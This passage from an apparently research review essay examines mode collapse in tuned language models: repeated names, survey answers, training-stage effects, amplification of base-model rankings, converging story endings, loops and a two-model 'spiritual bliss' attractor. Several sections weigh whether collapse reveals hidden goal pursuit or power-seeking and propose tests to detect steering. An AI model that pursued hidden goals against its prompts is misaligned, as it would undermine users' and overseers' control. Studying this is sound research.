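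The models could also do much better without any ban. The researchers had them write a story with blanks for the names and list several sets of names with a probability for each. A program then drew one set, and repetition fell by 89% on average. In the lighthouse study, Hamilton and Mimno found that the source documents could not account for how often the pattern appears, so Mozo Quesada and colleagues overstate the result when they describe the study as tracing a pattern all the way to its source documents.

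### Collapse from too few examples

Even perfectly varied tuning data can reduce a model's variety if there isn't enough of it. Suppose a model learns the odds of a fair coin from four flips and copies the frequencies in that sample. Random errors toward either heads or tails make its output more repetitive. Two flips of the real coin match half the time. If the sample had three heads and one tail, two of the model's own flips match 62.5% of the time, which is also the average over all possible sets of four flips. With a hundred flips to learn from, the average is 50.5%.

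Skobelev, Fithian and Han generalise this in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*. Let *p* be the true probabilities of the next token, *q* the fitted model's probabilities and *b* the model's average error over many repeated fits. Write *C* for the chance that two independent draws match, which is the sum of the squared probabilities. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[C(q)] - C(p) = \text{variance of } q \;+\; \lVert b\rVert^2 \;+\; 2\,p\cdot b$$

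The variance and the squared error are never negative, so both push towards collapse. The last term can have either sign. When the model still gives too little probability to the common tokens, as a network with random starting weights does, the last term is negative and can outweigh the other two.

They checked this on two artificial languages whose true probabilities they knew. They trained 10,000 small GPT models for each language, 100 at each of 100 sample sizes. When they trained models from random starting weights, the models with the least data produced output that was too varied, but at most of the larger sample sizes the output was more repetitive than the language. When they started from a model that already favoured a few common tokens, the variance and squared error still caused most of the collapse.

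They found something similar in real language models trained on people's answers to social surveys. Before tuning, one model, Qwen3.5-2B, gave answers about as varied as people's. After a small amount of tuning on the American General Social Survey, its answers matched each other 2.2 times as often as people's did, but tuning on more data restored the variety. Beyond roughly 3,000 examples, all four models were within 10% of the human level on all three surveys.

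This offers a simple explanation for some collapse in chatbots. OpenAI's 2022 recipe used about 13,000 prompts with written answers, covering every kind of request, so very few can have been requests for a random number. In the survey experiments, however, people had answered the same question in many different ways. If each prompt in the tuning data has only one answer, or all the answers come from similar writers, collecting more answers of the same kind won't restore the missing variety.

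### Which stage removes the variety

Earlier studies differ on which tuning step reduces variety. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite work by Liu in which supervised tuning preserved variety and DPO removed it. In Parikh's study, one-word answers lost most of their variety during supervised tuning. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* summarises a 2024 study by Kirk and colleagues, which found that RLHF made summaries less varied but made no meaningful difference when models followed general instructions.

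Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tried to explain such conflicts with three families of OLMo 3 models, all tuned from the same 7-billion-parameter base. The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the Instruct models answer directly. The RL-Zero models are trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base, without supervised tuning or DPO. Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks and used embeddings to measure how far apart the answers were in meaning. The changes are percentages of the base model's variety.

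| Family | Supervised tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Karouzos and colleagues think the data matters more than the method. The supervised data for Think came from just two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct models started from the Think model after its supervised tuning and were then tuned a second time on supervised data from more sources, which restored a median of 40% of the lost variety. So supervised tuning reduced variety in the first round and increased it in the second, much as Skobelev and colleagues would predict.

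DPO removed about a tenth of the variety the Think models still had, and more than a third of what the Instruct models had. The Think models had little variety left when DPO began, which explains part of this difference, though perhaps not all of it. The two families' preference data also differed, and since Instruct was built on top of Think, the comparison can't fully separate the effect of the data from that of the order of training.

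The loss of variety also depends on the task, because some of the lost variety was mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues measured only correct answers, 83% of the loss remained on a test of following precise instructions. Less than 10% remained on one set of programming problems, so tuning had mostly removed wrong programs there. Researchers studying stories and researchers studying code could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

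In creative writing, the tuned models used a wider range of words than the base model, but their stories became more alike in meaning. This matches gwern's complaint that measuring entropy one token at a time can miss a repeated ending.

The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's variety even though they trained for reward with no KL penalty, which in theory should lead to collapse at the optimum. But they were far from the optimum, solving only 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for Think. Their rewards also had little to do with fiction, and judges preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. They may have stayed varied on such tasks because training had hardly changed them there.

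Imitation removed most of the variety in Think, while training on outcomes alone removed very little in RL-Zero, which is awkward for the goal-pursuit account. Severe mode collapse is therefore poor evidence that developers trained a model on outcomes. Outcomes may still have influenced Think indirectly, because DeepSeek-R1, one of its two teachers, was trained with reinforcement learning. They may have had an indirect influence on text-davinci-002 as well.

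## Whether collapse keeps the base model's ranking

If tuning only makes likely tokens likelier, a tuned model's most probable answers should be the ones its base model already ranked highest. The other answers should become less probable but keep their order, so that some setting or prompt can bring them back. If either prediction fails, plain amplification is wrong, but the changed-prior and tuning-data accounts could still be right.

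### What 97 rules out

The number 97 was first used to argue for amplification. The reader who doubted that any conversational goal favours 97 thought Christiano's guess explained it better. But the base model davinci slightly preferred 42, and *Mysteries of mode collapse* reports that text-davinci-002's ordering of the numbers appeared uncorrelated with davinci's or code-davinci-002's.

This rules out plain logit scaling on that prompt, which would have made 42 the clear favourite and left 97 further behind.

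Tuning could still have changed the ranking slightly before sharpening the distribution. In the invented example below, the base model slightly prefers 42, and tuning adds 0.5 to the logit of 97 before raising all the probabilities to the power of 8.

| | 42 | 97 | Each other number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.5% | 1.0% | 0.98% |
| Base model, power 8 | 22% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| Base model with 97 raised | 1.5% | 1.6% | 0.98% |
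| The same, power 8 | 15% | 33% | 0.5% |

In the last row, 97 leads with a third of the probability, well within the range janus saw, and 42 comes second. The high rank of 42 fits an exception janus noted, that 42 was often text-davinci-002's top choice as well. When a hundred numbers are almost equally likely, a tiny change can reorder them, so a lack of correlation is less surprising here than it would be for a question with one obvious answer. Janus reported no correlation coefficient, only that the orderings appeared unrelated.

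With this change, amplification explains why the model gives its top number such a high probability, but not why that number is 97. Something else has to have made 97 slightly more likely at the start, perhaps an accident in OpenAI's tuning data.

Sharpening also never increases entropy. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* found that an RLHF model's output had higher entropy than the base model's on some prompts, so tuning must have done something else on those prompts.

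### Comparing rankings across whole answers

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), Lin and colleagues compared rankings one token at a time. They had a tuned model answer a question, then gave the base model the same question and the answer up to a certain point. They called a position unshifted if the tuned model's next token was the base model's first choice, marginal if it ranked second or third, and shifted if it ranked lower. Tuning substantially changed the probabilities at only a small share of positions.

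*The Imitation Game* (2026) repeated the analysis on models trained to reason in a program-like way, using reasoning and mathematics problems. After supervised tuning, 78.9% of positions were unshifted and 5.5% were shifted, leaving 15.6% marginal. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores several answers to the same prompt against each other, changed the base model's rankings less than supervised tuning did.

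Agreement at nearly four in five positions is weaker evidence for amplification than it seems, because the test makes agreement easy. Many tokens only finish a word or follow from grammar, and any competent model would choose them. The base model is also given the tuned model's answer up to each position, so it doesn't have to produce that text itself. If the disagreements were spread evenly, a base model writing alone at temperature 0 would choose a different token by about the fifth, and the rest of its answer could then be quite different.

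*Nudging* (2024) found that Llama-2-70b, Gemma-2-27b and OLMo-7b disagreed with their tuned versions more often when the base model was uncertain. Several continuations are usually acceptable at such points, so mode collapse can happen there. The high average agreement comes largely from points with few plausible continuations. But a small change in probabilities can easily reorder continuations that were almost equally likely, so such a change followed by sharpening could also explain these disagreements.

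Rankings can also change when there is one right answer. Li and colleagues found that when predicting the last word of a story, the tuned Llama 2 models ranked more wrong words above the right one than their base models did.

### Seven was already the favourite

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) makes a much better case for amplification. It compares Llama 3.1 with four models tuned from it, which avoids the confusion over base models in 2022. One is Meta's Llama-Instruct. The other three are Tülu models, one with supervised tuning, one with DPO and one with the full recipe, which adds reinforcement learning. West and Potts asked each model, at 8 and 70 billion parameters, for a random integer from 0 to 10 until they had 1,500 valid answers.

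The base models spread their answers fairly evenly but chose 7 most often. The tuned models chose 7 much more often, and Llama-Instruct chose it most of the time. The tuned models' answers were roughly ten or more times as far from an even spread as the base models' answers, by a standard statistical measure.

Sharpening would produce this pattern. If a base model gave 7 a probability of 13% and each of the other ten numbers 8.7%, raising the probabilities to the sixth power and renormalizing would bring 7 to about 53%. People asked for a random number also tend to say 7, so the tuning data may have strengthened the preference.

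The tuned models' numbers became much more evenly spread when the models were asked for ten random integers in a row, and the full 70-billion-parameter Tülu model came closer to an even spread than the base model did. But the tuned models achieved this largely by avoiding repeats. A truly random sequence of this kind most often contains three repeats, and only about one in 650 has none. The base models also produced three repeats most often, while every tuned model most often produced none.

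If tuning had only made 7 more likely at every step, the sequences would have filled with sevens. Sharpening could have produced sequences without repeats only if the base model already ranked unused numbers slightly above used ones. A tuned model can therefore vary its answers within one reply while giving nearly the same answer in every new conversation.

West and Potts also had the models play games in which predictable players lose. In rock paper scissors, a program looked up the model's probabilities before each move and played whatever beat the model's most likely move. In hide and seek, it searched the model's most likely hiding place. The scores for the 70-billion-parameter models are the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

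| Player | Rock paper scissors | Hide and seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random | 0.0 | 71.4 |
| Base | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tülu, supervised tuning | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tülu, DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu, full recipe | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −50.1 | −38.0 |

The tuned models were more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss. The base models were about equally predictable after wins and losses, and slightly less so after ties. Raising every probability to the same power would make all moves more predictable, but it shouldn't create a new dependence on the last result. The games took different courses, which could account for some of the difference.

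In a small poetry contest, human judges found the base models' poems the most original, while the tuned models' poems seemed less original but more pleasant. This difference could come from raters' preferences as easily as from the base model's probabilities.

### How far tuning narrows the choice

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the narrowing over whole texts. Their branching factor estimates how many equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at an average step. With *H* for the entropy of the whole text, in natural-logarithm units, and *N* for its length in tokens,

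$$B = e^{H/N}$$

A model that always chose between three equally likely tokens would have a branching factor of 3. Yang and colleagues sampled 50 continuations per prompt from base and tuned versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, on tasks ranging from exam questions to news and stories.

Tuning cut the branching factor two- to fivefold overall. At the start of a reply, it could fall from 12 to 1.2. Over five tokens, a branching factor of 12 gives about 250,000 equally likely openings, while 1.2 gives two or three. Tuning affected the branching factor much more than the model's size, its generation or the amount of detail in the prompt did.

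The sampling settings probably exaggerate the gap. Yang and colleagues used nucleus sampling with a cutoff of 90%, so when one token has a probability of 92%, no other token can be sampled. A base model that gives three tokens probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% can still produce all three.

The branching factor also usually fell as a text got longer, in both base and tuned models. When Yang and colleagues replaced the first part of the text with random tokens, the branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model continued, in both kinds of model. So the narrowing within a text mostly comes from the model conditioning on its own output. Tuning lowers the overall branching factor and makes the early fall steeper.

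Yang and colleagues suspected that tuning works mainly by changing a few early tokens, such as an opening "Sure", and that the base model already continues such openings in relatively few ways. To test this, they had the base model Llama-3-70B write answers, with the smaller tuned model Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplying one word whenever the base model's top token had a low probability. Most of these words came early, and the branching factor dropped quickly.

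On this explanation, a changed ranking at the start of a reply can narrow everything that follows. Suppose a base model starts 5% of its replies with "Sure", and those replies are much more predictable than the rest. If tuning makes "Sure" nearly certain, the output becomes predictable even if each later token keeps the same probability given the text before it, so tuning need not scale up all the logits. The changed-prior account fits this result well, because "Sure" is evidence that the text is a helpful assistant's reply.

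But the experiment's design partly produces this result. The tuned model supplied words exactly where the base model was least certain, and almost any words would have removed the uncertainty at those points. A more convincing test would insert a single tuned-style opening, let the base model continue alone, and compare the result with what follows an equally long opening in another style. A low branching factor also doesn't show that the two models converged on the same answers.

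Yang and colleagues also measured the branching factor across training stages, using story prompts. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, supervised tuning reduced it by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter version, the reductions were 14.9% and 25.6%. In another family of models, supervised tuning lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35. DPO and PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm OpenAI used in its 2022 recipe, then each lowered it to 2.17, so PPO's rewards for whole responses narrowed the choice of next token no more than DPO did.

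### Recovering variety at the output

Raising the temperature did not undo the collapse on the bugs question. Janus reasoned that if a simple adjustment to the output can reverse a change, the change must itself be simple, whereas reversing this collapse would require knowing what the next-word probabilities should be. West and Potts similarly used temperature to account for differences in entropy, and report that the tuned models' problems with random numbers persisted.

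Changing the prompt can make answers more varied. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang and colleagues asked models for several answers, such as five jokes about coffee, with a probability for each. In creative writing, this produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as asking for one answer directly.

This supports the amplification account. Scaling up the logits doesn't change the most likely reply to any prompt, including one that asks for a range of answers. The model's most likely reply to a request for one joke is its top-ranked joke, but its most likely reply to a request for five jokes with probabilities is a list, which can include jokes it would almost never give alone. A program can then pick one joke from the list at random, as Mozo Quesada and colleagues did with character names.

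Some of the gain may come from asking for a list. The tuned models in West and Potts's number test avoided repeating themselves within one reply, so five jokes in a list will tend to differ whether or not they match what the base model would have written. The stated probabilities may also be unreliable, because a model can write "15%" next to a joke even if it has no process that produces that joke 15% of the time.

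Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, measured how far a model's choices can diverge from the probabilities it states. They described a distribution to Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small tuned model, and asked it to draw one outcome. On five of six common families of distributions, the model stated the right family and parameters for 90% to 100% of the targets. The prompt named the family and parameters and usually listed the probabilities too, which made this easier than it sounds. But when told that a coin lands heads 0.5% of the time, the model gave heads a probability of 67.8%.

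No temperature can correct the coin's probabilities, because the model ranks the two outcomes in the wrong order. Raising the temperature moves the probability of heads down towards 50% but never below, and lowering the temperature makes heads even more likely. Across the tests by Arabi and colleagues, the best method that needed no training removed only 19% of the error. A base model might also rank heads and tails in the wrong order, so the coin result doesn't prove that tuning reversed them. However, Arabi and colleagues cite evidence from others that tuning moves a model's samples further from the requested distribution.

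They then trained the model with a reward that depends on its other answers. The model answers the same prompt many times. If the target gives answer *x* a probability of *q*(*x*), and a share *s*(*x*) of the other answers are also *x*, then the reward for *x* is

$$A(x) = 2\,\big(q(x) - s(x)\big)$$

Suppose the model answers the coin prompt 64 times and gives heads 43 times. Each "heads" gets a reward of 2 × (0.005 − 42/63), or −1.32, while each "tails" gets +1.36. Training makes heads rarer until its share is close to the target. An ordinary reward model can't do this because it scores each answer separately.

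After one to three hours of training on a GPU, the probability of heads fell from 67.8% to 4.1%, still about eight times too high. On 100 targets from families the model had not seen in training, the median error was 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, after allowing for the error a perfect sampler would make by chance. Larger models without this training did no better than the small one had before it. So a model can learn to sample more faithfully, but this is closer to teaching it a new skill than to uncovering variety that tuning had hidden.

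### When prompts stop working

Examples in a prompt sometimes restore variety, as they did with janus's descriptions of letters. Gwern pointed to a less successful attempt, in which Sawicki and colleagues asked GPT models for poems in the style of Walt Whitman, who is known for not using rhyme. Even with 17 example poems in the prompt, only about a quarter of the generated poems avoided regular, rhymed stanzas and resembled Whitman's.

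Dierking and colleagues tested explicit instructions in a controlled experiment. They used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, one for each side of one of six cultural differences, such as individualism versus collectivism. They used supervised tuning to train a separate copy of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 towards each side of each difference, which made 12 runs per model. They also used DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama 3.1.

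Under supervised tuning, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all questions they had not seen. This happened even when a model had leaned towards the other side at first, so tuning reversed its ranking.

Dierking and colleagues then explicitly told the models to answer from the other side's point of view. This worked very well before training, but less and less well as training went on. Under RLHF and DPO, it also worked less well when the KL penalty was weaker. When the instruction failed on a multiple-choice question, the model gave the trained side's answer whichever side the prompt specified.

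Plain scaling can't produce this failure, because if the right answer ranked first under an instruction before training, it would still rank first after scaling, with a larger lead.

Dierking and colleagues tested whether the models could no longer identify the other side's answer or were refusing to give it. They described a point of view and asked which answer expressed it. On most questions where the models failed to follow instructions, they also misidentified the matching answer. Further training only on identifying matching answers restored much of the lost ability to follow instructions, though the models mostly kept their new default. The models also lost this ability later when they answered in their own words, and some that no longer picked the other side's option could still argue for it.

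The experiment shows that a new prompt can't always restore what tuning removed. It doesn't show how often ordinary chatbots lose the ability to follow such instructions, because the training was deliberately one-sided and used only multiple-choice questions. GPT-4.1 mini had also been tuned extensively before the experiment, so it didn't start as a base model.

### How much amplification explains

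None of these results shows what percentage of mode collapse is amplification. To calculate that, a researcher could raise the base model's probabilities to the single power that brings them closest to the tuned model's, then measure the remaining difference. The published comparisons mostly count shared top tokens or measure total entropy, and neither method separates sharpening from reordering.

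Amplification explains collapse best when the base model already has a favourite answer and tuning doesn't favour a different one, as with 7 in Llama 3.1. It probably also explains why many rarer answers come back when a user asks for several at once. It explains collapse less well at the start of replies, on opinions that the tuning data favours, and on choices like 97 where the base model had almost no preference. Mode collapse is common in those cases, so amplification, though probably a large part of the explanation, is seldom all of it.

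The training method may also affect how much the ranking changes. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of answers the model itself produced, while supervised tuning can train it to imitate text it would rarely have written. This would explain why GRPO disturbed the rankings less than supervised tuning did in *The Imitation Game*. If so, amplification should describe RLHF better than it describes FeedME.

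A changed ranking doesn't favour goal pursuit over the other accounts either. A model steering towards an ending would sometimes produce tokens that its base model ranked low, but so would a model that had copied its tuning data or one whose tuning had made politer text more probable. To distinguish them, an experimenter has to look at how the text continues after something has pushed it off its usual course.

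## Story endings and repeated replies under disturbance

When janus changed words in the middle of text-davinci-002's replies about bugs, the text usually returned to its original closing sentence. A model steering towards that sentence would behave this way, but so would a model that had learned to close such replies with it. A commenter on *Mysteries of mode collapse* raised this problem. The commenter agreed that text-davinci-002 had collapsed and no longer behaved like a base model, but thought most of the examples had explanations other than "consequentialism", or choosing actions for their results.

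### The sceptical comment

The reader pointed out that in the replies about bugs, the second statement always contrasts with the first and never affects the last, which stays "up to the individual". Replies whose earlier sentences built a case for the conclusion would have been much stronger evidence of goal pursuit. The reader thought the wedding parties might have provided such evidence if anyone could have reproduced them.

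Janus's edits mostly support this objection. After one edit, the closing sentence came back word for word, although the text had just described people who believe in bugs as naive. But "never" is too strong, because another edit did change the conclusion. Presenting two opinions also sensibly prepares for the conclusion that everyone must decide for themselves. A better edit would replace the middle of the reply with a proof that bugs exist. If the model then raised doubts about the proof before giving its usual ending, it would seem to be preparing for that ending, whereas adding the ending straight after the proof would look like following a template.

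The reader's second objection was that the attorney's exit takes only one step. Once the narrator has said he was kidding, almost the only reasonable continuation is that he calls the idea absurd and Lemoine is sad. Janus's restart from a later point doesn't answer this, since a later start leaves even fewer steps to the exit. The exits that untuned davinci wrote also support this objection. A convincing example would need early lines that make the exit possible and have little other reason to be there, such as the narrator mentioning that he has a train to catch.

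Another objection under the post concerned the wedding story that followed a section break. Janus had suggested that the break might be a kind of power-seeking, in the technical sense of moving to a position from which more outcomes are possible, because it frees the text from the constraints of the earlier story. The objection was that OpenAI's RLHF rewards a single output, so a model trained this way would never have had a reason to value anything after that output.

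This objection is right about the training but probably wrong about the section break. A section break is a line in the model's text and doesn't end the output. In janus's retelling, the model's completion went on to describe the wedding party, so the new story was probably inside the output that the reward model would have scored. This isn't certain, because nobody published the sample or the length of the training outputs. If the sample was longer than those outputs, the new story could have started after the point where scoring normally stopped. The objection would be stronger against a claim that the model ended one output early to improve the next, but janus's suggestion doesn't depend on that claim.

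Starting a new story within the scored output still doesn't show that the model has foresight. Suppose early in training one output in a thousand happened to contain a section break followed by something cheerful. RLHF would make every token in that output more likely, including the break. After many such updates, the model could habitually write section breaks in gloomy stories without predicting what comes after them.

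### Convergence without a goal

Text can converge on one ending even if no step looks ahead. Suppose each sentence of a story has a fixed chance *p* of entering an ending that the text never leaves, which mathematicians call an absorbing state. After *n* sentences, the share of stories in that ending is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

| Chance per sentence | After 10 sentences | After 20 | After 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
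| 0.5% | 5% | 10% | 22% |
| 2% | 18% | 33% | 64% |
| 10% | 65% | 88% | 99% |

An edit that pulls a story out of the ending only restarts the count, and at 10% the story returns after ten more sentences on average. Someone who read only the finished stories might think the writer was determined to reach that ending.

Small changes in the chance per sentence can also make one ending nearly universal. If a story has a 2% chance per sentence of turning into a wedding and a 0.5% chance of turning into a funeral, and it cannot leave either one, four in five stories will eventually reach the wedding. Raising the first chance to 10% brings the share to 95%. Real stories can usually leave an ending, but they can still spend most of their length in it. If the text enters an ending with a chance of 10% per sentence and leaves it with a chance of 2%, a long story will spend about 83% of its sentences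 there.

Each of the three accounts that don't involve a goal could explain why tuning raised the chance of entering an ending, so a return to the same ending is compatible with all three.

### Blocking the usual route

Blocking a story's usual route to an ending should help show whether the model has that ending as a goal. Suppose a model's stories normally reach a wedding through a proposal, and an experimenter rewrites the scene so that the proposal fails and the suitor leaves the country. If the model has no goal, the chance of a wedding might fall from 10% to 1% per sentence, and 18% of stories would then reach one within 20 sentences, instead of 88%. A model pursuing a wedding should find another way, perhaps through a second suitor, a sister's marriage or a jump of ten years.

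It should do this even when the new route is an unlikely continuation of the story so far. The experimenter can use the base model to measure how unlikely it is. If the base model gives a section break a probability of 0.1% at that point and the most likely ordinary continuation 30%, the odds are 300 to 1 against the break. Squaring the token probabilities raises those odds to 90,000 to 1. If a tuned model wrote the break in half of the blocked stories, token-level amplification couldn't explain it.

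Sharpening over whole texts is harder to rule out, because it can favour an unlikely step that leads to very predictable text. The experimenter should choose an ending that the model can word in many ways, so that no single version is very probable. The model could also pass the test through a learned habit of writing section breaks. To check for this, the experimenter could also forbid section breaks and use obstacles unlikely to have come up in training.

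Adding more obstacles to the story would help rule out shifted token probabilities as the explanation, since a text predictor should stop returning to a gentle ending once the story is grim enough.

In a prediction close to this test, Janus expected the wedding model to write section breaks more often when the original story offered no short and plausible transition to a party, for example because the prompt was unlike anything in training. Janus also expected more section breaks with further training, and similar behaviour in other overtrained models. The post doesn't test these predictions. Testing the first would also require the cost measurement, because a section break becomes a more natural choice for any writer when a story has no obvious continuation.

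Janus also suggested that RLHF might first produce separate attractors for different prompts, which would merge into one as training continued. A developer could check this by saving copies of a model during training and giving each copy the same stories to continue. But a merger alone wouldn't show that the model was pursuing a goal, since rewarding one kind of text would make it more common across prompts.

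The edits to the bugs replies changed what came before the closing sentence but left that sentence as easy to write as before, so they were not a blocked-route test. Of the 2022 cases, only the section break in the wedding story resembles one.

### Repeated plots and endings

Researchers have since studied much larger collections of stories, mostly by comparing finished texts rather than interrupting them. In an early example, *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration*, Hamilton (2024) sampled 4,374 stories from three OpenAI models. Collapse increased across successive versions of GPT-3, and the collapsed models could no longer write from many different perspectives. Hamilton attributed this to overfitting during tuning. The study concerns a story's implied author more than its ending, and it fits gwern and xuan's suggestion that tuning narrows the range of writers a model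 can imitate.

Plots show a similar loss of variety. *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025) covers 11,800 stories generated by OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, 50 for each of 236 countries. Each prompt asked for a 1,500-word "potential" story and named a nationality. For nearly every country, the main character lived in or returned to a small town and settled a minor conflict by reconnecting with tradition and organising community events. The stories included national symbols but played down real conflicts.

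Changing the country is a mild disturbance, and the plot stayed the same. The prompt may have encouraged this, since asking for a typically Norwegian or Kenyan story invites traditional themes. Romance was almost absent, so the wedding parties of the older stories had not carried over. A goal behind both sets of stories would have to be broader, such as harmony or good feeling, and a goal that broad is easy to fit to many stories after the fact.

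Other work points to a preference for pleasant outcomes. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey, cites research by Tian and colleagues in which models' stories had uniformly high positive valence (pleasantness of emotion) and low arousal (intensity of emotion) compared with human writing. The survey also describes a 2026 study of stories about people without citizenship, in which ChatGPT and Gemini defaulted to a hero's journey with positive feelings and economic success, leaving little room for trauma or irregular migration status.

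The low arousal is weak evidence against the idea that these models are trying to make stories as happy as possible. An overtrained sentiment model wrote about parties, while these stories are pleasant and calm. Changed expectations explain that combination more easily, since text that avoids offence and distress is often both pleasant and calm. The survey also reports that readers found human endings more surprising than models' endings and preferred them. If tuned models are steering towards endings that readers like, they are not doing it very well, though they could still be steering towards endings that a reward model scores highly.

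Models can also repeat violent plots. *Creative Convergence or Imitation?* (2026) gave several models the same opening of a Chinese story to continue and analysed the plots from three of the models. The order of events sometimes differed, but the plots followed largely the same logic and tended strongly towards battles. This counts against the idea that models pursue peaceful endings whatever the prompt. Genre is a simpler explanation, since any writer is likely to continue a fighting story with a fight.

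Stories can be similar because of their genre as well as because of mode collapse, so telling the two apart requires a comparison with human stories. Thennal and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, studied ten models using prompts and human stories from a Reddit creative writing forum. They measured how similar the narratives were with human judgements and three automatic methods. The models' stories were consistently more alike than the human stories. Frontier models in particular converged on a generic "mean" narrative that was close to individual human stories, but their stories lacked the variety of human writers as a group.

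Amplification would produce a typical story that keeps coming back, provided the base model already gave that story a high probability. Raters who like familiar text would add to this effect. Thennal and Hatzel also found that neither raising the temperature nor telling models what to avoid did much to reduce the similarity. The second result resembles the name experiments, in which models replaced forbidden names with other names that they then used repeatedly. But a model can move to its next most likely plot without having the goal of producing any particular plot.

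Similar endings may also result from similar openings. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, 49.1% of the stories contained a name, a profession and a location that were all on a list of 61 common words. One example by Gemini mentions the lighthouse in its first sentence and Elias in its second. Two stories that both begin with an old man alone in a lighthouse will probably have more similar endings than two stories chosen at random. The repeated plot elements that *Style over Story* (2025) describes as "echoed" across outputs and models could build up in the same way. To study endings separately, researchers would have to give a model very different openings, or stop its stories halfway and change the events so far.

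### Loops and long conversations

Language models can get stuck repeating themselves without any tuning, as the base model davinci did in some of its greentexts. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues described the mechanism in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019). Each repetition of a phrase raises the probability that the model will repeat it again. Xu, Liu and colleagues found the same effect for whole sentences in *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022), and it was stronger for sentences with a higher initial probability.

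Suppose a sentence has a 10% chance of being repeated, and each repetition triples the odds of another. The chance rises to 25%, then 50%, 75% and 90%. At temperature 0, the loop becomes permanent as soon as repetition is the most likely continuation. The loop is then an absorbing state created by the earlier repetitions. Next-token training rewards this behavior, because a line that has already appeared three times in a song or a list is more likely to appear again.

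Janus showed two completions in which text-davinci-002, at temperature 1, repeated a summary from the prompt almost word for word. The base model, davinci, didn't copy the summary in the same way. Janus thought tuning sometimes seemed to strengthen base models' existing bias towards repetition, as the amplification account predicts. But janus noted that copying from the prompt couldn't explain every case, since the attorney's exit repeated nothing in it.

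A model can also settle into a cycle when someone asks it to vary a text. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) had models paraphrase a sentence, then paraphrase the result, and so on. The paraphrases often ended up alternating between two versions, even when the sampling was more random.

At temperature 0, repeated paraphrasing must eventually cycle if each paraphrase depends only on the previous one and texts have a maximum length. There are only finitely many such texts, so one must eventually recur, and the same sequence will then follow it again. The cycle is surprisingly short, but a strong bias toward one paraphrase of each sentence would explain this. If the most likely rewording of the first version is the second, and vice versa, the model will alternate between them without having either as a goal.

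Anthropic let two copies of Claude Opus 4 talk freely to each other and described the results in the model's system card (May 2025), a report on its testing. In 90% to 100% of the conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness or their own existence. Most conversations later moved on to cosmic unity and spiritual language, sometimes with Sanskrit, emoji or near-silence. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor and said it had emerged without intentional training for such behaviour.

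This looks more like the wedding parties than like the bugs replies, because conversations reached a similar state from many starting points. But both copies have the same leanings, and each copy's reply becomes the other's prompt. If each reply is slightly warmer or more reflective than the last, the effect can build up over thirty turns without either copy aiming at the final state. Tuning data or changed expectations could explain the initial leaning.

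Anthropic also saw the pattern in some automated tests that gave models a task or role, including harmful ones. About 13% of those interactions reached the spiritual state within 50 turns, which is the share that a constant chance of about 0.3% per turn would produce. The tasks therefore seem to have kept most conversations out of that state, at least for 50 turns. A tester could look for steering by pairing Claude with a partner that keeps changing the subject back to an unrelated task. If Claude were steering, it would neglect the task to return to the spiritual theme, and it would find new ways to return when the partner blocked the old ones.

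### The same answers from different models

When separately trained models give the same answer, the cause may be something they share. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) compared more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations. Each model answered each request 50 times. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average embedding similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

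Some answers from different models shared the same wording. Asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two Qwen models gave an identical motto for a social media page about success and wealth, which is less surprising because the same company made both.

Much of this similarity comes from answering the same request, but Schaeffer and colleagues found that this doesn't explain all of it. Pairs of answers from the original study passed the 0.8 threshold two to three times as often as pairs that expressed different ideas. In the original data, the river metaphor appeared in 90.2% of 2,150 answers from 43 models, an even higher share than in Schaeffer and colleagues' own data.

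The measurements don't show how much of this is collapse, because neither team had a reliable set of human answers to compare against. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so a model that outputs "river" may be accurately reproducing a common human comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a few answers from online workers but left them out because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

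They also questioned how far the models' answers had converged. In the original study, the 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight of 25 models. That number would have been about 22 if the answers were completely mixed, and one if they were completely separated by model. So a model's answers still tend to resemble each other more than they resemble other models' answers.

Jiang and colleagues left the causes open but suggested shared data and contamination by text from other models. Both explanations fit the tuning-data account. Amplification could also produce the agreement, because base models trained on similar web pages will often have the same most probable answer before tuning.

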